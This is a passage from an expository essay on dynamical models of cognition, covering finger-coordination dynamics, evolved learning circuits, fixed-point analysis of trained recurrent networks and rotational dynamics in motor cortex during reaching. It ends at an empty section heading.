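with φ set to its value at the fixed point. The expression in brackets is the eigenvalue. For the in-phase pattern it is −a − 4b, which is always negative, so that pattern is always stable. For the antiphase pattern it is a − 4b, which is negative only if b/a is greater than 1/4. The two further fixed points are unstable whenever they are separate from the antiphase pattern. They are ridges on either side of the antiphase valley, and they close in on it as the fingers speed up.

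With a set to 1, the numbers are:

| b/a | In-phase eigenvalue | Antiphase eigenvalue | Distance from antiphase to each ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −3 | 76° |
| 0.5 | −3 | −1 | 60° |
| 0.3 | −2.2 | −0.2 | 34° |
| 0.2 | −1.8 | +0.2 | no ridges |

At b/a = 1/4, the ridges meet at the antiphase pattern and turn it from an attractor into a repelling point. *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement* gives the same threshold and identifies the change as a pitchfork bifurcation. For example, if the ratio is 0.5 at one cycle per second, the switch should come at two cycles per second. The model alone does not predict the critical speed, because researchers have to measure how a person's b/a depends on speed.

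The equation connects the switch to other observations. As b/a falls from 1 to 0.3, recovery from a small disturbance of the antiphase pattern becomes 15 times slower. If the fingers are subject to constant random noise, as in many versions of the model, their relative phase should therefore vary about four times as widely at 0.3, shortly before the switch, as at 1. The in-phase pattern should also become less stable, but remain more stable than the antiphase pattern. *Differing Dynamics of Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Coordination* reports that both patterns become less stable at higher speeds, and that the in-phase pattern is the more stable of the two at high speed.

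The equation also implies hysteresis: the current pattern depends on what happened earlier. When the fingers slow down again, the antiphase valley reappears, but the fingers stay in the in-phase valley. Van Gelder reported that people can resume the antiphase pattern only somewhat below the speed at which it collapsed. Without noise, the equation gives the same speed for the antiphase valley's disappearance and return. The difference may arise because the new valley is very narrow at first. At b/a = 0.26, the ridges are only 16° from the antiphase pattern, so a small error would push the fingers out of it.

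### Why unlike pairs behave alike

The same two patterns appear in systems with very different parts. *Multistability and metastability* lists a person's own limbs, two people moving together, a person coordinating with an avatar, and a rider on a horse. To dynamicists, this suggests that coordination follows laws that do not depend on the particular muscles and neurons involved.

A symmetry argument shows why it might. Let the rule be φ′ = f(φ), and suppose the two moving parts are interchangeable. Swapping them turns φ into −φ and reverses the direction in which φ changes, so f(−φ) = −f(φ), which gives f(0) = 0. Since phases of π and −π are the same, f(π) = −f(π), so f(π) = 0 too. Both patterns are therefore fixed points whatever the parts are made of, and the parts affect only whether the patterns are stable. A horse and its rider are not interchangeable, so the argument applies to them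 only approximately. Modellers add terms to the equation to account for such differences.

According to Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action*, Haken, Kelso and Bunz's model began as two coupled oscillators, one for each limb, and the phase equation follows from approximations that include slowly varying amplitudes. *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination* likewise describes the laws of coordination as derivable from a lower level. Here the lower level is still fairly abstract, since each oscillator stands for a whole moving limb.

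When a and b are positive, the basic equation allows no stable patterns with intermediate phases, but *Two dimensionless parameters and a mechanical analogue for the HKB model* notes that such patterns occur in a variety of situations.

The finger model explains the switch using relative phase, a measurable relation between two movements, without assuming that it represents anything. This is a success for the replacement claim, but the model covers only part of what participants did. They had to understand an instruction and start in the antiphase pattern, and the equation takes that starting point as given.

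### Evolving a network that relearns

In *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, Wheeler argues that the most compelling reasons for a dynamical view of cognition come from research on agents that act in an environment. Beer evolved simulated agents of this kind because the designer of an evolved agent does not decide how it should solve a task. For example, the agent in Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

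Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, evolved recurrent networks that learn which of two smells belongs to edible food. They based the task on experiments with the sea slug *Aplysia*. In environment A, food with the first smell is edible and food with the second is not. In environment B, it is the other way round. Each trial has the same structure:

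1. The network receives one of the smells for 10 units of time.
2. The smell stops. For the next 10 units, the network should have its mouth open if the food is edible and closed if it is not.
3. After a delay of 8 to 10 units, the network receives a reinforcement signal for 10 units. The signal is positive if the mouth was in the right position and negative if it was not.
4. After another 16 to 24 units, the next trial begins.

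The environment can change between trials without warning. The network then makes a mistake, and from that one mistake it has to change its response to both smells. Three simpler strategies score at most 50 per cent on random sequences: always doing the same thing, always giving the same response to each smell, and repeating whichever action last earned a reward.

The networks follow a rule much like the one at the start of the first section, with a separate time constant for each neuron and a squashing function that runs from 0 to 1. Each network's weights stay fixed throughout its lifetime. A genetic algorithm started with 500 random networks. In each generation, it kept the best and replaced the rest with networks made by altering or recombining successful ones. The researchers had to lengthen the trial sequences in stages, because networks that evolved on short sequences often failed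 on longer ones.

Eight of ten searches with three-neuron networks succeeded. The best network scored 99.97 per cent in a test on 500 sets of all possible ten-trial sequences, each with one change of environment. It also succeeded on some longer sequences of up to 50 trials.

### Freezing the input to find the attractors

Since the weights do not change, the network can store information about its environment only in its activity. To find out how it does so, Phattanasri and colleagues mapped the network's fixed points with the inputs held constant in each of five conditions: no input, the first smell, the second smell, positive reinforcement, and negative reinforcement. They then followed the network's state through real trials, in which each change of input replaces one set of fixed points with another.

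With no input, the network has two attractors, which appear on the left and right of the researchers' plots. In environment A, the network's state rests near the right one. When the first smell arrives, the state stays on the right and the mouth opens. Positive reinforcement leaves the state there. If the environment then changes to B, the first smell opens the mouth again, which is now a mistake. The negative signal pulls the state toward the upper left. When the signal ends, the state is in the left attractor's basin of attraction, the region from which states move toward that attractor. The next time the first smell arrives, the state starts from the left and follows a different path, and the mouth stays closed.

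The network therefore records the type of environment by which of two basins its state is in. This is similar to the one-unit switch, except that a negative signal has to move the state in either direction, depending on where it starts. While the negative signal is held constant, the network has only one attractor. If the signal lasted long enough, the state would reach that attractor wherever it started, and would then go to the same basin for both types of environment. The network works only because the signal ends while the state still depends on where it started. Phattanasri and colleagues observed that the state often fails to reach an attractor before the input changes.

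Beer and Williams (2015) call freezing the input a quasistatic approximation. The map for the current input gives the exact direction and speed of the network's movement at each moment. Treating the attractors on that map as the network's destination is approximate, because the input may change before the state reaches them. The method is most accurate when the input changes slowly compared with the network's state.

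### A finite state machine in the dynamics

Phattanasri and colleagues also recorded the network's state at the end of each smell and each reinforcement signal. The states formed separate clusters, which the researchers labelled by environment and by the signal that had just ended. They traced how the network moved between clusters and extracted a finite state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input.

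The machine classifies the environment correctly and produces the right action for each smell. It has two more states than it needs, because the network takes an extra trial to settle after the environment changes. The other successful networks with constant weights also implemented finite state machines, which differed from one search to another but all reduced to the same minimal machine. This is good evidence that the minimal machine helps explain why the networks succeed, since it describes something they have in common.

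The researchers warn that the extracted finite state machine summarises the network's normal operation and is not equivalent to its dynamics. The clusters need not be attractors, so the network may be able to hold some states only for a limited time. The machine also does not show how the network would respond to a large disturbance. The two accounts make different predictions about what would happen if the negative signal were much longer. The finite state machine does not represent durations, so it predicts that the network will still switch correctly, whereas the maps of the dynamics predict that one of the two switches will eventually fail.

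The discrete structure may also come largely from the task, which has two smells, two environments and two correct actions. Phattanasri and colleagues think this is why the networks were hard to evolve, and they point out that most learning in animals is less rigid. *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent* (Izquierdo and Harvey, 2007) studies agents that search for food and learn which of two temperatures goes with it. Their networks also have fixed weights and can relearn during the agents' lifetimes.

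Unlike the governor, the food network responds to something that cannot be determined from its current input. Between trials, the network receives neither the smell nor the reinforcement signal, but its state still depends on the environment and determines what it will do next. By the definition used here, the basin it is in is a good candidate for a representation of the environment. The dynamical account explains how the network holds and changes this state without reference to what the state represents. To explain why being in the left basin leads to correct actions, one has to add that the network is usually in that basin when the environment is B.

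A representation of this kind can be hard to see in single neurons. The third neuron's output is nearly identical to the mouth neuron's in environment B and nearly its mirror image in environment A. So during a response, the third neuron's output alone does not reveal the environment, but comparing the two outputs does.

Networks could learn without changing their weights, and letting the weights change did not make success more likely. When Phattanasri and colleagues allowed the weights to change during a network's life, all their searches with four or five neurons failed, and only two of 15 with six neurons succeeded. In the best of these networks, the weights changed about as fast as the neurons' activity, so they acted more like extra neurons than like a slow store of what the network had learned. The researchers caution that they ran too few searches to properly compare networks with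 fixed and changing weights.

### Comparing the sizes of two objects

Beer and Williams (2015) studied networks whose task depends even more clearly on something absent. An agent watches one object fall, then has to catch or avoid a second falling object depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the first. The agent must therefore retain some trace of the first object's size when the second one falls.

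Beer and Williams analysed the agents in two ways. In the dynamical analysis, they froze the sensory input at successive moments and found the network's attractors at each one. Early in the second object's fall there is a single attractor, and the network's state moves toward it in every trial. Later, a bifurcation produces two attractors. The paths from different trials then separate into two bundles, one ending in catching the object and the other in avoiding it. The attractors themselves keep moving as the input changes.

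The other analysis used information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if a neuron's activity shows which of two equally likely sizes an object had, it carries one bit of information about size. Beer and Williams tracked mutual information over time to find which neurons carried information about the first object and where that information was at the end of the first stage. In the second stage, one neuron carried the most information about relative size when the catching and avoiding paths were furthest apart.

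The results are compatible, but neither analysis summarizes the other. A path through state space describes one trial, whereas mutual information is defined only across many trials because it depends on how a neuron's activity varies with the size of the object. Mutual information also measures correlation, so it cannot establish that the network uses the information. The dynamical analysis helps establish this by showing when small differences in the state start to lead to different actions.

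Beer and Williams regard the analyses as complementary. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer compares the two theories to mathematical lenses that one can apply to any system, and thinks researchers should ask what kind of explanation each provides. This position is weaker than van Gelder's in 1998 because it does not treat the computational and dynamical views as rival hypotheses about what the mind is.

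### Whether the equations explain

Van Gelder answered the objection that dynamical models only describe behaviour by noting that the equations of planetary motion are a standard example of scientific explanation. He accepted that a poor dynamical model may merely fit a curve, but he attributed this to the faults of the particular model rather than to dynamical models in general. In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter standard, arguing that a dynamical model explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto the parts of the mechanism that produces it and the causal relations between those parts. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein deny that an explanation has to break a system down in this way.

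Zednik (2011) partly accepts the received view that dynamical explanations are covering-law explanations, the kind that Bechtel contrasted with mechanistic ones. He accepts it for the finger model, where the law is the phase equation and the main circumstance is speed, but argues that other dynamical models describe mechanisms. One of his examples is Beer's agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds, because its analysis identifies parts of the system and what they do.

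The finger model does poorly by Kaplan and Craver's standard. Relative phase is a property of the pair of fingers, not of either finger, and the model does not specify which tissues produce a and b. The original pair of oscillators is closer to a mechanism, though still a coarse one. The symmetry argument, however, explains why such different systems share the same two patterns, which a list of each system's muscles would not do.

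The food network easily meets the standard, since each variable in its equations is the state of one neuron and each weight is a connection. But this mapping does not give each neuron a separate role in remembering the environment, because the memory depends on basins of attraction that all three neurons create together. A model can therefore correspond to a mechanism part by part even when the explanation does not assign a separate role to each part. This is usual for trained recurrent networks, where researchers have every equation but still need to find out how the network works.

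Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that Beer's models can reveal mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations, and can also provide genuine dynamical explanations. If a simple agent performs a task without a particular kind of representation, an animal's success at the same task does not prove that the animal has one, though the animal may solve the task differently from the agent.

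### Causes at the level of the population

*Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a different defence of dynamical models. It argues that breaking a system into parts and giving each a job does not work well for the cortex, because many cortical neurons respond to several things at once. The task variables correspond to patterns across a population of neurons, and the computation is the movement of the population's state.

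The paper applies the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, in which one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second while other relevant variables stay the same. The variables can be single neurons or whole populations. A dynamical model of a population explains a behaviour if it correctly predicts how changing the input or the population's state would change the behaviour.

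One objection is that the population's state is made of neurons, so the neurons cause the behaviour and the dynamical model merely redescribes what they do. The paper replies that population variables are often the better choice because they are more stable. The same low-dimensional patterns recur across animals and behavioural states, and persist when individual neurons change. This reply requires that different ways of producing the same population state have nearly the same effect on behaviour. If it mattered which neurons an experimenter used to move the state, the population variable would leave out part of the cause.

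The author cites Vinograd and colleagues (2024), *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, to show that precise interventions on neural populations are possible in practice. If a population has a line attractor, pushing its activity along the line should have a lasting effect, while the effect of pushing it off the line should soon fade. Recordings alone are weaker evidence, because activity that stays near a line might be following a steady input from elsewhere in the brain.

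These predictions involve no content, but the experiment's title also describes the attractor as encoding an affective state. Supporting that description requires the further step of showing that position along the line matters to the animal in the way an affective state would. The 2026 paper includes such a step in its general argument, where its author counts population variables as representations because changing a particular content changes the system's output in a corresponding way. On this view, the interventions that make a dynamical model explanatory can also provide evidence for representations, so passing the interventionist test does not favour the replacement claim.

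## A three-bit memory network and the search for fixed points

The network that learned which smell meant food had three neurons, so researchers could plot its whole state space and see where its attractors were. Trained networks often have hundreds or thousands of units, which gives their state spaces too many dimensions to plot this way. Sussillo and Barak devised a numerical search for fixed points that works in large networks. They tried it on three such networks: one that stores three bits, one that generates sine waves, and one that averages pulses.

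### How the search works

The easiest way to find an attractor is to run the network until its state stops changing. Running the update rule backwards finds points that repel in every direction, because reversing time turns them into attractors. Neither method finds saddles, since a state near a saddle moves away along some direction whichever way time runs.

Sussillo and Barak's search does not follow the network's own motion. Let F(x) be the rate of change at state x, which is the right-hand side of the update rule. They define

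q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

This is half the square of the network's speed at x. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. Finding fixed points therefore becomes a matter of minimising q, which standard software can do. The full procedure is:

1. Choose an input and hold it constant. For a network that has to remember brief pulses, the natural choice is no input.
2. Run the network on its task and record the states it visits.
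3. Start from one of those states and adjust it repeatedly to reduce q. Do the same from many other visited states.
4. Keep the points where q has fallen to practically zero as fixed points, and those where it is below a chosen cut-off as slow points.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each point, with its eigenvalues and the directions they belong to (its eigenvectors).
6. Run the network from states just beside each unstable point to see where it goes.

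### From one unit to a cube

The one-unit switch, x′ = −x + 2 tanh(x), shows how minimising q differs from running the network. It stores one bit in its two attractors, at about ±1.915, and has a third, unstable fixed point at 0.

A unit that starts at 0.5 climbs to 1.915 when it runs normally, but minimising q from 0.5 leads to 0. The unit's speed is 0.42 at 0.5 and peaks at 0.53 near 0.88, so the search lowers the speed by moving down toward 0. Every positive start below 0.88 leads the search to this unstable point, which the running network always leaves.

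Three such units with no connections between them store three bits. Each unit has three fixed values, so together they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points, arranged as a cube:

| Units at 0 | Number of points | Place on the cube | Growing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | corners | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | midpoints of the edges | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | centres of the faces | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | centre of the cube | 3 |

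The corners are attractors, and each holds one combination of bits. The edge and face points are saddles, and the centre repels in every direction. To flip one bit, the network's state moves along an edge from one corner to the next, and the saddle at the midpoint is the threshold. If a unit rests at −1.915 and receives an input of 1, it takes about 3.1 units of time to reach 0. If the input ends before then, the unit returns to −1.915 and the bit does not change.

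### The trained three-bit network

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on the same kind of memory, which engineers call a flip-flop. The network had three inputs and three outputs. Each input was usually zero but delivered a pulse of +1 or −1 at random times. Each output had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two.

The units had random connections, and training changed only the weights that produced the three outputs. Since the outputs fed back into the network, changing these weights also changed its recurrent dynamics. Nothing in the training specified that the network should have attractors.

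The researchers drove the network through all 24 single-bit changes (eight memories with three bits each) and picked 600 of the visited states as starting points for the search. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Two had four growing directions. The remaining 16 were saddles with one growing direction and 999 shrinking ones. When the network started just beside one of these saddles, it moved away to an attractor.

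To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took the change from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and raised the pulse strength from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's path came closer to a saddle. Past a certain strength, the state crossed over and settled at the new memory. One would expect this if the saddle marks the threshold.

The trained network has more saddles with one growing direction than the cube of separate units has edges, and Sussillo and Barak note that two attractors can have more than one saddle between them. They found no obvious use for the two points with four growing directions. The search may have missed others, because it started only from states along the usual transitions.

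In *FixedPointFinder*, Golub and Sussillo (2018) repeated the exercise with a 16-unit LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory. They again found eight attractors, with saddles between them. Their software calculates the derivatives automatically, so researchers can apply the search to many kinds of network without working out the formulas by hand.

### Sine waves and moving averages

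The second network had 200 units and received a constant input whose size specified the frequency of the sine wave it should produce. There were 51 input values, with target frequencies from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. Because the input never stopped, Sussillo and Barak kept it on during the search and treated the network under each input value as a separate dynamical system.

For each input, the network's state travelled round a loop with a fixed point in the middle. The four slowest waves also had a fixed point outside the loop. The central point had 198 shrinking directions and two growing ones, whose eigenvalues were the complex pair a ± ib. Near such a point, the state spirals outward, turning b radians per unit of time. The values of b agreed closely with all 51 target frequencies, even though the loops lay far from the fixed points.

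The linear approximation therefore explains the wave's frequency but not its size, because an outward spiral in a linear system would keep growing. The squashing function must be what stops the growth and keeps the output between −1 and 1.

The third network had 100 units. It received pulses of random strength between −1 and 1, 5 to 30 seconds apart, and had to output the average of the last two. It had to store both values separately, because when the next pulse arrived it had to drop the older value and keep the newer. A designer might build this memory as a plane attractor, which is like a line attractor but holds two quantities.

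Training produced an approximate version, a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At each point, two eigenvalues were close to zero, and perturbations in the other 98 directions decayed quickly. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, which left little time for drift along the sheet. When Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds, the state drifted noticeably, in a pattern organised by two fixed points that matter little for the task.

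They also tested how much of the network's behaviour the slow points could explain. They replaced the network with a series of linear systems, always using the Jacobian of the slow point nearest the current state. After each pulse, the linear systems had to store the new value and move the previous value into the older slot. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous one, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27. The linear systems therefore reproduce the storage well but the move only roughly.

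The sheet also persisted when the researchers added random noise to the recurrent weights. Its slow points stayed in about the same places but became less slow. The output drifted, but its mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average.

### What the bits explain and what the saddles explain

Like the basins of the food network, the attractors of the three-bit network are good candidates for representations. They preserve the sign of a pulse after it ends, and the output weights use them to give the right answer.

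Describing the states by their bits also keeps the account very short. Six kinds of pulse can arrive while the network is in any of eight memories, which makes 48 cases, and all of them follow the rule that a pulse sets the matching bit to its own sign. A dynamical account without labels would have to give the destination for each case separately, unless the network were just three unconnected units. Then it could be just as short, because the landscape would be that of one unit repeated three times. The trained network has irregular extra saddles, but the rule about bits still holds.

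But the rule doesn't cover a pulse of strength 0.4, whereas the position of the saddle determines whether such a pulse will flip the bit. A list of stored bits also doesn't explain why a memory survives a small disturbance. In the dynamical account, it survives because the state returns to the attractor. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about the same network, and each covers cases that the other leaves out.

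There is evidence that attractors help networks succeed at memory tasks. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, estimated how many attractors a network had at different stages of training. They ran the network from many different states under the same input and counted the distinct states it settled into. Most standard networks began with only one attractor. On tasks that required long memory, networks learned only once the number rose.

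That correlation could have arisen because learning creates attractors as a by-product. So Lambrechts and colleagues adjusted networks before training to give them more attractors that ordinary inputs could reach. The adjusted networks learned the long-memory tasks much better, though they were sometimes less precise. One task was to repeat a number from the start of a sequence, and separate attractors can probably hold such a graded value only approximately.

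### Fixed points that the search misses

Minimising q from many starting points is not guaranteed to find every fixed point. The number of starting points varies widely between studies. Sussillo and Barak used 600 for the three-bit network, while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each rhythm: the network's average state and five slightly disturbed copies of it. That may be enough to find a fixed point at the centre of a rhythm, but it is a poor way to look for distant ones.

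Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, describe a more systematic search. They choose a direction c in state space and consider every state where the network is moving exactly along c, forwards or backwards. These states satisfy

F(x) = αc

where α is a number that can be positive, negative or zero. A network of N units gives N equations, and there are N + 1 unknowns, because α is unknown as well as the N activations. The solutions therefore normally form a curve, called a directional fibre. Every fixed point is on it, since F(x) = 0 is the case where α is zero. A computer can follow the curve in small steps and record each place where α reaches zero.

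Both fibre-following and conventional searches can miss hundreds of fixed points when a network has a great many. In one network of 64 units, following a fibre found 694 fixed points that a conventional search missed, while the conventional search found 476 that the fibre method missed. The fibre method may have missed these because a fibre can consist of several separate pieces, and following one piece does not reach the others.

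The fixed points of some networks can be found exactly. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues studied networks whose units output zero for negative activations and pass positive ones through unchanged. With M units, the signs of the activations divide the state space into 2^M regions, and the update rule is exactly linear inside each one. One can solve for the fixed point in a region and check that the solution lies there. Checking all 1,024 regions of a ten-unit network is manageable, but a 100-unit network has about 10³⁰.

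The SCYFI algorithm searches from random starting points instead of trying every region. The search is heuristic, so it may miss some fixed points, but those it returns are exact. It also finds cycles, in which the network repeats a sequence of states. Minimising q misses these because no state in a cycle is fixed.

If the recurrent weights have low rank, so that they act through only a few independent patterns, the network can reach only some of the regions. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) uses this to make a complete search possible, and reports an example with 17 fixed points. An approximate method given the same number of matrix inversions generally did not find them all. The complete search again takes a lot of computation as the rank rises.

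### How slow is slow enough

Analysts must choose how small q has to be for a point to count as slow, and the choice affects what they find. A point where q is 10⁻⁴ moves at a speed of about 0.014. At that speed it would travel about 0.4 in 30 units of time, so it is hardly fixed. At q = 10⁻¹⁰ it would travel about 0.0004. For their linear substitute, Sussillo and Barak compromised by using points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. A stricter cut-off gives better linear approximations, while a looser one gives better coverage of the sheet. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) used 10⁻⁸ and reports similar results with other cut-offs.

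Requiring fixed points to be exact can also mislead. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) notes that training requires a network to hold a state only for a finite time, so we should expect its fixed points to be approximate. The study let navigation networks settle for varying numbers of steps, then tried to decode an agent's position from their states. Accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, as the networks moved on to fixed points unrelated to the task.

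A slow point can matter even when there is no fixed point nearby. A steady input of 0.55 is just enough to remove the negative attractor of the one-unit switch. Starting from −1.915, the switch takes about 26 units of time to reach 0, compared with 3.1 for an input of 1. It spends most of that time near −0.88, where the attractor and the ridge met and vanished. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost. It appears in the search as a local minimum of q with a value above zero.

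*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) explains that the theoretical support for the linear approximation comes from the Hartman–Grobman theorem. The theorem guarantees that a network behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation only close to a hyperbolic fixed point, where every small displacement either grows or shrinks at first order. In a continuous-time network, this means that no eigenvalue has a real part of zero.

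Line and plane attractors fail this condition because their eigenvalues along the line or plane are zero. For the two-unit line attractor, for instance, the linear approximation misses the slow decay of the stored value. Smith and colleagues say the problem has not seemed serious in practice. The results for the moving average suggest that this is because the decay can take much longer than the task.

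### The same memory without saddles

Smith and colleagues list two further drawbacks of the standard method. It produces a collection of fixed points without specifying which one to use for a given state, and errors build up when the linear approximations are run for many steps. They address both by training the recurrent network together with a linearised copy of itself.

The copy takes its Jacobians from the recurrent network. A small auxiliary network takes the copy's current state as input and outputs the point around which to linearise. Training penalises the combined system if these points are not close to fixed or if the copy's state departs from the recurrent network's. When training succeeds, every state has its own fixed or slow point, and the copy can stay accurate for a whole trial.

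They tried this on a version of the three-bit task, using a gated network of 100 units. Ordinary training gave the familiar arrangement of attractors at the corners with saddles between them. Joint training gave eight marginally stable points, where some displacements neither grow nor shrink appreciably. Looser searches found more marginally stable points between the corners, and no saddles. Starting joint training from the weights of an ordinarily trained network gave the same result.

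At each of the eight points, a pulse that should flip a bit pushes the network's state in a direction along which displacements persist. Other pulses cause almost no movement in those directions. For example, when the first bit is already 1, a negative pulse on the first input has a lasting effect but a positive one does not. Because the response to input at each point filters the pulses, the network does not need a ridge to separate one memory from the next.

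The memory probably needed to be only marginally stable because it did not have to last long. At each step, an input had a two-thirds chance of delivering a pulse, so the chance that a bit had to last five steps without one was about 0.4 per cent.

Both networks can be described as storing three bits, but the saddles explain only how one of them does so, not what any network must do to store three bits. The description in terms of bits also omits a difference that an experiment could reveal. A weak pulse should leave the first network at one corner or another, but it might leave the jointly trained network somewhere in between.

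Joint training can change how a network works, so it is not much help for explaining an existing network. Smith and colleagues suggest that the change may still be useful, because it pushes networks toward solutions that linear approximations describe well.

### When the input keeps changing

The map of the three-bit network describes its dynamics when there is no input. It shows what happens after a pulse ends, but the dynamics are different during the pulse. The task suits the method because the gaps between pulses give the state time to settle. Many tasks supply new input at every step, as with the evolved agents whose attractors Beer and Williams mapped one moment at a time.

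*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies images and updates its state over internal steps called ticks. The network's stored history changes at every tick, so its fixed point moves too. The study found that the state follows the moving fixed point almost exactly one tick behind. A fixed-point account works here because the network is strongly attracting. At a typical fixed point, the largest eigenvalue has a size of about 0.15, so each tick removes most of a displacement.

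The study also tested untrained networks of the same design, a control that many fixed-point analyses lack. These networks were attracting too, with a typical value of 0.05. The attraction therefore comes with the architecture, and any explanation of why the trained network classifies images correctly has to depend on the locations of the fixed points.

The Champalimaud Foundation's *Improving the language for describing neural computation* argues that the field often overemphasizes features such as fixed points, and that this limits which solutions researchers consider plausible. It is a short statement of a research aim and gives no example. The food network offers some support, since someone who knew only its attractors would have predicted the wrong behaviour. But the sine-wave network shows that a fixed point can matter even if the state never goes to it. The network's state never visits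 the fixed point in the middle of its loop, yet the eigenvalues there give the right frequency for all 51 waves.

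## A network that produces reaching movements

Researchers have long argued about which properties of a movement neurons encode in motor cortex, a brain region that helps control voluntary movement. Some of them eventually proposed instead to treat the neurons together as a dynamical system that generates movement. Unlike in most of the earlier cases, this dynamical account was a direct rival to a representational one, and the two sometimes predicted different results.

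### Tuned neurons or a pattern generator

On the older view, a motor cortex neuron's firing rate represents properties of the movement, such as the hand's direction or velocity. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, write this view as

r(t) = f(param₁(t), param₂(t), …)

where r is the firing rate of one neuron and f is its tuning function. A common choice for direction is r = b + k cos(θ − θ₀), where θ is the direction of the reach and θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction. If b is 20 and k is 10, the neuron fires 30 times a second for a reach in its preferred direction and 10 times a second for the opposite reach.

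Real neurons in motor cortex fire in a less orderly way. A neuron's firing often rises and falls several times during one reach, and the reach that makes it fire most can change partway through. On average, a neuron's pattern of firing across different reaches while the monkey prepares to move is almost uncorrelated with its pattern during the movement.

The rival view starts from the equation

r′ = f(r) + u

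Here r is the list of all the neurons' firing rates, f describes how those rates change each other, and u is input from outside. The equation has the same general form as the update rule of a recurrent network. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, explain the idea with a pendulum. Every swing follows the same law, but it also depends on where the pendulum is released. Similarly, preparing a reach puts the neurons in a particular starting state, and the dynamics generate the movement from that state. A neuron's firing may still correlate with the direction of the reach, but only as a by-product.

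### Rotations during reaching

Churchland and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex and neighbouring premotor cortex of four monkeys. They made 469 single-neuron recordings with individual electrodes and another 364 recordings with implanted arrays. Some of the array recordings picked up several neurons. On each trial a monkey saw a target, waited for a signal, and then reached. The researchers varied the targets, the required speed and the barriers in the way, which gave 27 to 108 kinds of reach in each data set.

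They looked for rotations because these occur in rhythmic movement. When a leech swims or a monkey walks, the state of the neural population follows a loop, like a pendulum's velocity plotted against its position. Reaching is not rhythmic, so there was less reason to expect a loop.

Their method, jPCA, works as follows:

1. Average each neuron's firing over repeats of the same reach. Then subtract its average over all reaches, which leaves only the differences between reaches.
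2. Find the six patterns of activity that account for the most variation, using a standard method called principal component analysis. The population's state is now six numbers, x.
3. Find the matrix M that best predicts how x changes, using x′ = Mx, but allow only matrices that produce pure rotation.
4. Plot the states in the plane where M rotates fastest.

In two dimensions, a pure rotation has the form x₁′ = −ωx₂ and x₂′ = ωx₁. The state circles the origin at a constant distance and at ω radians per second. Its starting point determines the radius of the circle and the phase of the rotation.

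The researchers applied the method to the 200 milliseconds in which activity changes from preparation to movement. The state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, including reaches in opposite directions and reaches with opposite curves. The starting point, set by the monkey's preparation, largely determined what followed. The best plane captured 28 per cent of the variation on average, and two or three planes together captured 50 to 70 per cent.

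Step 3 allows only rotation, so it will fit some rotation to any data. Churchland and colleagues therefore compared its fit with that of an unrestricted matrix. The rotation fit the neural recordings nearly as well as the unrestricted matrix did, but it fit much worse for simulated neurons tuned to velocity, or to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Recorded muscle activity also rotated only weakly.

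### Why preferences reverse and speed does not matter

A rotation can explain why a neuron's preferences change. Suppose a neuron's firing follows x₁, and two opposite reaches start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). During preparation, the neuron fires more for the first reach. After half a turn, which takes about a quarter of a second at 12 radians per second, the two states have swapped places and the neuron fires more for the second. Someone who looked only at this neuron might conclude that it had changed what it encodes, although the rule governing the population stayed the same.

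If neurons encode the hand's movement, their activity should unfold faster when the hand moves faster, whereas a fixed dynamical system can generate fast and slow reaches with the same rotation speed. In two monkeys that made fast and slow reaches on instruction, the rotations were larger for fast reaches but slightly slower (8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one monkey, and 12.2 against 13.5 in the other). This is good evidence against simple tuning to velocity, because the rotation could have been faster for fast reaches.

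Churchland and colleagues also showed that rotations could in principle drive muscles. They reproduced the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, by adding the outputs of a fast and a slow rotation. The two frequencies stayed the same for every reach in a data set, and the fits correlated with the recordings at 0.97 to 0.99. But they fitted two amplitudes, two phases and an offset separately for each reach, so a close fit does not establish that the brain produces muscle activity this way.

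### A network trained on muscle activity

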